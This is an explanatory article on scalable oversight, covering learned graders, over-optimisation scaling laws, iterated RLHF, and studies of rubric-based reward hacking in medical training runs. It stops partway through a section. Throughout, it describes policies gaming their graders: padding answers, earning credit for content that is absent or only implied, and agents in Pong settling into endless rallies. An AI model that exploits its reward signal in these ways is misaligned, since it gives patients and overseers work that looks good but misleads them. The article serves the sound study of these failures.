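# Scalable oversight with scarce experts: when learned graders need fresh expert critiques to stay reliable

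## Expert time, learned graders and the training loop that joins them

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems when good feedback on their work is hard to get. Part of the field deals with kinds of work that only a few people can judge, when a model in training produces far more of it than they have time to read.

As a medical example, suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a language model whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. One answer suggests a modest dose, with food, for a few days. Another advises against ibuprofen because combining it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and tells the person to ask a pharmacist about paracetamol. Both answers are fluent and sound careful. A physician would immediately see the danger in the first, but many other readers would not, and many clinical questions are harder than this one.

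A developer who wants more answers like the cautious one can use reinforcement learning. The model being trained (the policy) writes several different answers to a question (the prompt), and each answer gets a score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, and moves on to the next prompt.

What drives the adjustment is the advantage, an answer's score minus the average score of the answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers to the warfarin question get 40, 55, 70 and 75 out of 100. The average is 60, so the advantages are −20, −5, 10 and 15. A widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization also divides by the spread of the group. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey, write the result as

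$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. Only differences between answers to the same prompt survive this formula. A scorer that is ten points too generous to everything does no harm, but one that puts the 40 above the 75 pushes the model the wrong way.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can produce the scores by checking the final answer or running the code. No comparable check exists for the warfarin question, so the obvious source of scores is a physician, but scoring enough answers would take too long. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models directly on expert scores for two tasks, writing short stories and planning research experiments, and used up to about 100,000 scored outputs to get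 strong gains. This was feasible only because their "expert" was a stronger AI model. If a physician needed ten minutes per answer, 100,000 answers would take nearly 17,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work.

Developers usually deal with the shortage of expert time by using a learned grader, a model that scores outputs in the expert's place during training. (Papers also call it a reward model, preference model, verifier or judge.) Some graders output only a number, while others are ordinary language models that follow grading instructions and write an assessment before giving a score. Either kind can grade continuously at little cost, but as Yang and colleagues note, its scores remain proxies for what the developer wants.

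Experts can teach a grader with scores, critiques or rubrics. A score alone gives the least information. A critique is a written assessment of one output that describes its strengths and errors, with or without a score. For example, an expert might write, "recommends ibuprofen without asking about bleeding history; the dose would be fine for someone else." A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that applies to many outputs. An answer might earn thirty points for mentioning a drug interaction and ten for offering an alternative. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the stand-in expert wrote a detailed critique, reasoned about the score, and then gave a number from 0 to 100.

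### Too hard to judge, or too many to judge

Much of the writing on scalable oversight addresses a different problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the subject as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. If a model proposes a treatment for reasons no physician can follow, hiring more physicians does not help. For this situation, researchers have proposed methods meant to make the judge's task easier, such as debate, in which a model argues both for and against an answer and a human decides between the arguments.

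By contrast, any competent physician can judge an answer to the warfarin question, but not a hundred thousand such answers. Ye and Benton address this kind of problem, where only a small group can supervise well or a full evaluation takes too long. They cite an early description of it by Buck Shlegeris from 2024.

The line between the two problems is blurry. On any real budget, an answer that a specialist could assess only after a year in the literature is about as impractical to check as one that nobody could assess. Outputs can also move from one problem to the other. Yang and colleagues observe that human evaluation becomes more expensive as a model's reasoning grows longer, and that evaluators may need a model's help once tasks approach expert difficulty.

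Still, it matters a good deal whether experts can judge a task. When they can, a developer can use a physician's time to check whether the grader scored an answer correctly, for any answer and at any point in training. The developer can then measure progress by the number of expert judgements needed to reach a given level of quality. No such check is available when nobody can judge the task. All of this assumes that the physician's verdict is reliable, which is a separate empirical question.

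### Where the loop comes from

The practice of training a grader on human judgements, and refreshing it as the policy changes, took its modern form in robotics simulations and video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the game's score. Human contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that showed better behaviour. The learned grader assigned every clip a total reward, $R_1$ or $R_2$, and the researchers fitted it so that the predicted chance of a human preferring clip 1 was

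$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

which is the logic of chess ratings: the larger the gap between two ratings, the surer the prediction. Three processes ran at once. The agent practised against the current grader, the humans compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the grader learned from all the comparisons so far. Humans gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Seven hundred comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, and 900 comparisons, in under an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips.

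In one of their side experiments, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning and gave the grader no new ones during training. The comparisons came from a program that read the true score, not from people. The agents performed poorly and sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played rallies that repeated the same sequence indefinitely. As an agent's behaviour changed, it reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover, and the grader had captured only part of the real reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback during training.

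They also calculated that five thousand comparisons took about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage, against some $25 of computing. Because the two costs were so close, they saw little left to gain from economising on labels. That conclusion depends on who does the labelling, and it does not carry over to physicians who need minutes, not seconds, for each judgement.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the cycle to language models at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. About once a week, the team trained a new grader on all the comparisons to date, trained a new policy against it, and had crowdworkers chat with that policy to gather the next batch. The team reasoned that graders were least reliable at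 high scores, where they had little training data, and that a policy trained to score highly would supply the missing examples. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's replies more alike, so the team deployed several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

To check whether more data alone explained the improvement, Bai and colleagues compared two training runs with equal-sized datasets. One used about 44,000 comparisons from early models. The other used roughly 15,000 from each of three sources: the early models, replies that an early grader had picked as the best of several, and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed-data run. This is good evidence that feedback on better replies is more useful than the same amount of feedback on worse ones. It is weaker evidence for weekly refreshing itself, since a third of the mixture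 came from the simpler method of picking the best replies. The fresh data was also harder to learn from. The final grader agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons between early replies but on only 67% of those between replies from the weekly policies.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of a similar cycle with agents that follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated world. The first round alone took 55,000 episodes of interaction on a single tower-building task. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the field, calls the procedure "Iterated-RLHF" and describes it as effective but expensive and slow. That assessment concerns raters whom a company can hire by the hundred, rather than scarce experts.

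### Putting a stronger model in the expert's place

Testing a version of this cycle that uses less expert time requires measuring how good the resulting policy is, which itself takes many scarce expert judgements. Researchers get around this with a design called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues adapted from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra.

In the original version, the model knows more about the task than the non-experts and less than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of it without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people with no clinical training trying to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. The measure is the gap between what the non-experts achieve and what experts would have achieved in their place. *Steering LLMs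 via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same measure for people who want a software specification written but cannot fully say what they need or check what they get.

Bowman and colleagues ran a more modest experiment. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so no experts had to take part, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. On 100 questions from each of two tests, people working with the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These figures exclude one participant per test who did too well without help to count as a non-expert.

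Ye and Benton's arrangement keeps the name but changes the expert's role. Their expert is a language model that gives small amounts of feedback throughout training. Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert for short stories by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert for research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. The learned grader started as a copy of the policy, so it was also weaker than the expert. Ye and Benton ask how few expert judgements are enough, whereas Bowman and colleagues ask how well people can do without an expert.

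The great advantage of a stand-in is that it never runs out of time. Ye and Benton could train directly on its scores and so measure the ceiling, which nobody could do with physicians. That gives a scale for everything cheaper, the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method's expert score} - \text{starting expert score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{starting expert score}}$$

Direct training raised the expert score for stories by 39 points. A method that needed less expert time and raised the score by 13 points would have achieved a third of that gain.

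But the "expert score" here is the score Opus 4.1 gives under one particular prompt, so a policy that learned only to satisfy that model would count as a success. The stand-in's scores for the same story varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, but it is still a single judge that doesn't tire, whereas a panel of physicians may disagree about what a good answer is. The grader and the stand-in are also both language models and may share blind spots that a doctor doesn't have, which would make the grader look easier to correct than it would be in a clinic. Ye and Benton call the stand-in a simplification of real expert preferences, and they ran each method only once or twice.

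Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with human raters and with a program that read the true score, which gives a rough idea of how far a stand-in can mislead. In the robotics tasks, human comparisons were between half as useful and equally useful as the program's, apart from one task where they were clearly better. In most of the Atari games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number of program labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program labels. This gap is tolerable, but the raters were comparing clips a second or two long, and the gap may be larger for a page of clinical advice. Results with a stand-in are good evidence about how the loop works, such as whether critiques teach a grader more than scores do, but poor evidence about how many physician-hours it would need.

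### The loop

With an expert in place, human or otherwise, the procedure has four steps.

1. Train the policy against the learned grader. This produces thousands of answers and takes none of the expert's time.
2. Notice when the grader's scores part from the expert's. Sooner or later the grader's scores go on rising while expert scores stall or fall, a stage called over-optimisation. The grader's own scores look healthy throughout, so somebody has to show a sample of answers to the expert or find another warning sign.
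3. Stop and collect critiques. They should be on-policy, meaning that they concern answers from the current version of the policy, since those are the answers the grader is getting wrong.
4. Update the grader with the critiques, either by rewriting its instructions or by retraining it, and go back to training.

Bai and colleagues trained a new policy at that point in every round, while Ye and Benton mostly continued with the one they had.

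## Why training against a grader separates its scores from expert judgement

A grader can agree fairly well with an expert when training starts and still become unreliable within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton found this when they gave their weaker models the grading instructions they had written for the stronger models that stood in for experts. The weaker models' scores correlated positively with the expert scores, and training against them at first raised the expert scores, which then fell. At the best checkpoint before the decline, the policy had achieved only 8% of the possible gain on short stories and 39% on research plans.

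When a policy is trained against a grader, it moves towards answers unlike those used to train or test the grader. Training also favours whichever answers the grader overrates.

### Answers unlike those the grader learned from

Suppose a grader learned from answers to medication questions in which the longer ones mentioned the bleeding risk and the shorter ones left it out. Length is a decent sign of quality among those answers, so the grader may learn to reward it. If it does, a policy trained against it will write longer and longer answers, and the extra length will earn points even after it becomes padding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also use length as their example, and mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

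Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that collecting more answers from the starting policy does not keep a grader accurate as training changes the policy. Fitting a grader means choosing the parameters with the smallest average error on some set of answers. If those answers come from the starting policy, even unlimited data leads only to the best grader for that policy. Training needs the best grader for the current policy, and that grader generally has different parameters once the two policies differ. The argument assumes that the grader cannot reproduce the expert's judgement perfectly, so greater accuracy on some answers means less accuracy on others. This seems a safe assumption for a small model imitating a physician.

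In a toy example from Ackermann and colleagues, an action is a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the grader is a neural network with only four hidden units. The grader ranked points accurately near the policy's starting position. As the policy moved, the grader's accuracy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. Ackermann and colleagues then refitted the grader to the original data, giving more weight to points that the current policy was likely to pick. Three rounds of this brought the policy close to the optimum without any new labels.

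Their results with language models are harder to interpret. On a summarisation task, three rounds of the procedure gave a small model a win rate of 73.6% against reference summaries, as judged by a larger grader, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. But to limit noise, they flattened the weights so heavily that a pair of answers a billion times more likely under the new policy counted at most about 2% more. Training also included a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference version, and they reset that reference to the latest policy at each round. In single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for two rounds of the full procedure and 71.7% for three, so much of the gain may not have come from a better grader.

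### Picking out the grader's mistakes

Grader scores would diverge somewhat from expert judgement even if the grader's errors were purely random. This is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one the grader scores highest, without changing the policy.

Think of the grader's score as the expert score plus a random error. The answer with the top grader score is probably a good one, but it has probably also had a lucky error. If expert scores and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, then an answer with grader score $g$ has an expected expert score of

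$$\mu + (g-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{exp}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{exp}}^2+\sigma_{\text{err}}^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average expert score and the $\sigma$s are standard deviations. With an average of 60 and both standard deviations at 10, an answer that gets 90 from the grader deserves 75 on average. Half of the apparent improvement is error.

Still, 75 is better than 60, and Gao and colleagues point out that a higher grader score always goes with a higher expected expert score under these assumptions. Errors like these therefore explain why grader scores exaggerate the gain, but not why expert scores eventually fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the grader's training data.

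Selection can also produce a fall by itself if the grader is more erratic about bad answers than about good ones. In the warfarin example, a grader might score a fluent recommendation of ibuprofen anywhere from very low to very high, depending on whether it picks up the interaction, while cautious answers score consistently well. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for questions with right and wrong answers. Let the grader's scores be normally distributed, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones. If $\mu_c > \mu_w$ but $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, taking the best of a few samples helps, but with enough samples the top score tends to belong to a wrong answer. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

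$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If correct answers average 75 with a standard deviation of 5, and wrong ones average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, this comes to $e^{4.5}$, or about 90 samples.

Gao and colleagues give an example of selection on a single question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small grader selected the answers, and a much larger one supplied the expert scores. From ten samples, the small grader picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The expert scores were −0.34 for the tornado and 0.48 for the sponge. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, whose expert score was slightly higher than the sponge's. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions, and averages can follow other patterns too. *Inference-Time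 Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a case in which true reward falls first and then recovers under stronger selection.

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point, but it works poorly when the grader occasionally overestimates an answer by a huge amount. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that in experiments with such heavy-tailed scores, true reward rose and then collapsed despite the penalty.

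Reinforcement learning repeats this selection for high scores at every step. Answers that the grader overrates become more common, the next batch contains more extreme versions of them, and the policy's answers become less like those in the grader's training data.

### What one training step does to expert scores

Ye and Benton derive a simple estimate of whether the next step against a grader will help. The quantity that training is meant to raise is the average expert score of the policy's answers,

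$$J_{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to it, and $R_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert score. A training step changes the probabilities but not the expert's opinion of any particular answer, so the average changes by

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \Delta\pi(y\mid x)\,R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)\Big]$$

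Now suppose that the step raises or lowers each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage under the grader, $A_{\text{pr}}$, and does so for each answer independently:

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x) \approx \eta\,\pi(y\mid x)\,A_{\text{pr}}(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that depends on the step size. Substituting this into the previous line gives

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}}]$$

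where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers to them. Because the grader's advantages average zero for each prompt, using the expert's advantages $A_{\text{exp}}$ in place of the expert scores gives the same result. For one prompt, then, the expected gain is proportional to the covariance between the two sets of scores.

Applying the same formula to the grader's own scores gives $\eta$ times their variance, which is never negative. To this approximation, the grader's average score rises at every step whether or not the grader is right, so the developer can learn almost nothing about expert scores from a rising training curve.

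Here is the calculation for one prompt, with four equally likely answers before training and four different ones from the trained policy.

| | Expert scores | Grader scores | Grader advantages | Mean of expert score × grader advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60, 70, 50, 80 | 50, 70, 50, 70 | −10, 10, −10, 10 | +100 |
| After training | 70, 60, 75, 55 | 60, 80, 70, 70 | −10, 10, 0, 0 | −25 |

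With $\eta = 0.01$, a step before training moves the answers' probabilities from 25% each to 22.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 27.5%, and raises the average expert score from 65 to 66. After training, a step of the same size lowers the average expert score from 65 to 64.75, while the grader's average, which has already risen from 60 to 70, rises by another half point.

The size of the covariance depends on how widely each grader spreads its scores, which makes it awkward for comparing graders. Dividing by the two standard deviations removes this dependence and gives the advantage correlation, averaged over prompts:

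$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}}\mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{exp}}\mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{pr}}\mid x]}\right]$$

Before training, the standard deviations in the example are 11.2 for the expert and 10 for the grader, so the correlation is 100 / (11.2 × 10), or 0.89. After training, the correlation is −25 / (7.9 × 7.1), or −0.45.

The correlation suits Group Relative Policy Optimization particularly well because that algorithm divides the grader's advantages by their standard deviation. The estimated gain on one prompt is then $\eta$ times the correlation times the spread of the expert scores. The average correlation leaves out the spread, so a grader could have a high average by being right on prompts where the answers hardly differ in quality, even if it is wrong on a few where they differ a lot.

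The correlation between grader and expert scores should be calculated within each prompt. Suppose the expert scores two answers to a hard question 40 and 50, and two answers to an easy one 80 and 90, while the grader scores the first pair 50 and 40 and the second 90 and 80. The pooled scores correlate at 0.88 because both judges rate the answers to the easy question higher. Yet the grader has ranked both pairs backwards, and training against it would make answers to both kinds of question worse.

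In Ye and Benton's runs, the advantage correlation fell during training, and it tended to fall faster for graders that were easier to over-optimise against. Among similarly built graders, those with a higher initial correlation usually led to higher expert scores. Measuring the correlation cleanly took on the order of a thousand expert-scored outputs. Part of the decline may be harmless. If the policy's answers become more alike in quality, random grading errors of the same size lower the correlation. For example, if the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10, halving the standard deviation of the expert scores from 10 to 5 lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.45. This effect can't make the correlation negative, so a negative correlation means that the grader is systematically rewarding worse answers.

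### Why the estimate is too hopeful

Ye and Benton compared the estimate with the expert scores of a policy in training. The estimate predicted gains most of the time, even while expert scores were falling. Around step 560 of one run on short stories, it predicted a drop, but a much smaller one than actually occurred.

The estimate used for this comparison accounts for the fact that a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so any error in it does not come from assuming that each answer's probability moves independently. It measures how far the actual update moved the policy's parameters in the direction that would raise expert scores. This is still a first-order estimate, so it treats the effect of a small change in the parameters as linear.

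A tentative explanation is that expert scores rise gradually but can collapse suddenly if the policy becomes incoherent, hallucinates or writes at excessive length. In one run, the expert score dropped sharply at step 700 because the stories became much longer and switched between languages.

A straight-line estimate from a small sample could easily fail to predict such a collapse. Each training step in the story experiments used 64 answers, eight to each of eight prompts. If one answer in a thousand ran on until it hit the length limit, about 94% of these batches would contain no such answer, and estimates from those batches would not account for this kind of answer. Yet each update in favour of slightly longer stories could be making such answers more likely.

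A positive correlation is therefore only weak evidence that expert scores are still rising. In some later rounds of Ye and Benton's experiments, expert scores fell while the correlation was still positive. A negative estimate deserves more attention, because the estimates are usually too high.

### How far a policy can move before expert scores fall

Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. They used a 6-billion-parameter grader in place of human judges, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller graders of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller graders and tracked the large grader's scores, which stand in for expert scores here.

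They measured how far the policy had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. It is zero if the policy has not changed. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and the starting score set to zero, the score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-n sampling and $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ is the early gain and $\beta$ is how strongly the curve bends down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak, at $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ for best-of-n and at $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d = 0$ for reinforcement learning.

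| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert score at distance $d$ | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Expert score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 samples per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, and they doubt that it holds near the starting point. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve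 also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate grader.

With larger graders, expert scores peaked higher and at a larger $d$. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $\alpha$ the same for all grader sizes, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as graders grew. Small changes in $\beta$ can move the peak a lot because $\beta$ is in the exponent of the formula for its location. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak comes at $d = 4.5$ with a score of 1.8. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.35 moves it to $d = 6.4$ with a score of 2.2. The size of the policy made little difference to where expert scores peaked, though Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

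More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, graders of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same 2,000 four times didn't help. Penalizing distance from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the expert score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

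They found no clean rule for the amount of data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. In their model, the greatest possible gain in expert score is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of expert scores, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that the best of $m$ random draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, and that $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. Letting the policy move much further than $\log(pM)$ gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

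The returns on data diminish steeply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over this range, using a 70-billion-parameter grader in place of the expert, and the rule fitted the peak scores closely ($R^2 = 0.992$ for their smallest grader). A plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form is uncertain. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one, and all their comparisons were of that policy's answers. Their result is a reason not to keep collecting feedback on the starting policy, but it doesn't cover feedback on later versions.

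For that case, Gao and colleagues offer a calculation from their own curve. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new grader on fresh feedback before each one. Each stage adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, so the final score is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

This is a gain of $\beta d\log k$ over using one grader throughout, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. The fresh feedback reduces the losses in the $\beta$ term, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to unfamiliar answers. It does not change $\alpha$ or the loss from random errors, because each new grader makes its own.

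They did not test this calculation. It assumes that distances add up across stages and that every new grader is as good on its own stage as the first one was. The second assumption looks optimistic, because in the weekly training cycle of Bai and colleagues, the final grader agreed with crowdworkers less often on replies from later policies than on replies from early ones.

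## How graders failed in medical training runs

When a grader scores answers against a rubric, its scores can mislead in two ways. The grader may credit an answer with something it doesn't contain, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters to the patient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in training runs on medical and science questions at the data company Scale AI. A panel of three frontier models graded the trained models' answers in place of physicians.

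### The training runs

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it separately on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric from a public dataset. Language models wrote these rubrics, which average more than thirty criteria per medical question (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *RubricHub*).

For every answer, the grader decides whether each criterion holds ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$). If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, the reward is

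$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A negative weight marks something undesirable, and an answer earns those points by avoiding it. The datasets in these runs had no negative weights, so the reward was the share of the rubric's points that the grader credited. For example, an invented rubric for the warfarin question might have 10 points for warning about bleeding and 5 each for suggesting paracetamol, sending the person to a pharmacist, and listing the signs of internal bleeding. An answer credited with only the warning and the paracetamol would score 15/25, or 0.6.

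In each domain, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with the same training settings. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had no part in the training. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once.

Before training, the researchers compared the graders with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, agreed on 92.1%. Most of the weak grader's agreement was on criteria that the answers failed, so this measure makes it look more adequate than it was at giving credit. According to the panel, the untrained policy earned about 29% of the available points. If it also met about 29% of the criteria, the weak grader credited roughly 32% of them, and nearly a third of those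 credits were wrong. The same calculation for the strong grader gives about a sixth. Training makes credited behaviour more common, so the share of wrong credits is more informative than overall agreement.

### Credits that the whole panel rejected

The grader and the panel used the same rubrics and the same grading instructions, so any gap between their scores came from how they applied the criteria. To follow this gap, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer the same 300 test questions after every 25 training steps. They called a criterion newly credited if the grader credited it now but had not done so 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, counted by weight, that all three panel models reject:

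$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_t \cap P_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of criteria that the grader newly credits at checkpoint $t$ across all the test questions, $P_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. If the grader newly credits criteria worth 10, 5 and 5 points, and the whole panel rejects one of the 5-point criteria, the exploitation rate is 25%.

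| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak grader in medicine, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the policy also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points, although the panel gave their answers higher scores overall.

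In the medical run with the weak grader, the policy improved overall despite 65% of new credits being wrong. The panel's average score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was still 0.36 at step 450. Most of the real improvement came early, while wrong credits kept arriving, so they made up a growing share of new credits. The rate leaves out criteria that the policy used to meet and no longer does. Some of the 15–21% under the strong grader may be noise, because a borderline criterion can count as newly credited several times if the grader's verdict on it changes between checkpoints.

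HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provides a check from outside the training data. Mahmoud and colleagues used 1,000 of the conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Under the weak training grader, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but the scores in its appendix give about 19%. Under the strong training grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The weak grader therefore led to both a lower peak and a modest decline after it.

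The weak grader's scores did not show when to stop training, because they were highest at or close to the end of the run. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign called the self-internalization gap, which is computed from the policy's probabilities and peaked at about the same time as the panel's scores.

### Three kinds of grader error

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong, leaving out the medical content. The sentences fell into three groups of similar size. The examples in this table are invented and based on the warfarin question.

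| Error | Share of cases | Illustration: the criterion | Illustration: an answer credited by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Warns about bleeding and tells the person to ask a pharmacist | Warns about bleeding, but never mentions a pharmacist |
| Counting implied content as stated | 34.6% | Tells the person not to take ibuprofen | "Paracetamol is usually the first choice for a sore knee." |
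| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, so take it with food." |

The last of these would be the most dangerous in practice. The grader gives credit because the answer contains a warning about ibuprofen, but the reader learns how to take a drug they should avoid. In the second example, a sensible reader might guess that ibuprofen is a bad idea, but someone in pain who has some at home might not. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar error, "vacuous credit", where judges give high marks for information or advice that is absent from the answer.

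Nearly all the errors with compound criteria came from answers that met only one of the requirements joined by "and". These errors made up 32.9% of all cases. Li and colleagues included a principle that each criterion should test only one thing, but evidently many criteria still combined several. Splitting those criteria before training looks like an easy remedy.

The weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made nearly the same mix of errors. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors come from the difficulty of applying rubrics rather than from weaknesses specific to one model. That is plausible, but one model wrote all the error descriptions and another sorted them, which could have made the errors look more alike than they were.

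Finding these errors rarely requires a physician. For example, anyone who reads carefully can see whether an answer mentions a pharmacist. A developer can therefore remove many of these errors by paying for a better grader, without using expert time.

### A strong grader with an incomplete rubric

To test whether a better grader is enough, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The three panel models judged every pair twice, once with the rubric and once without. Without the rubric, they rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

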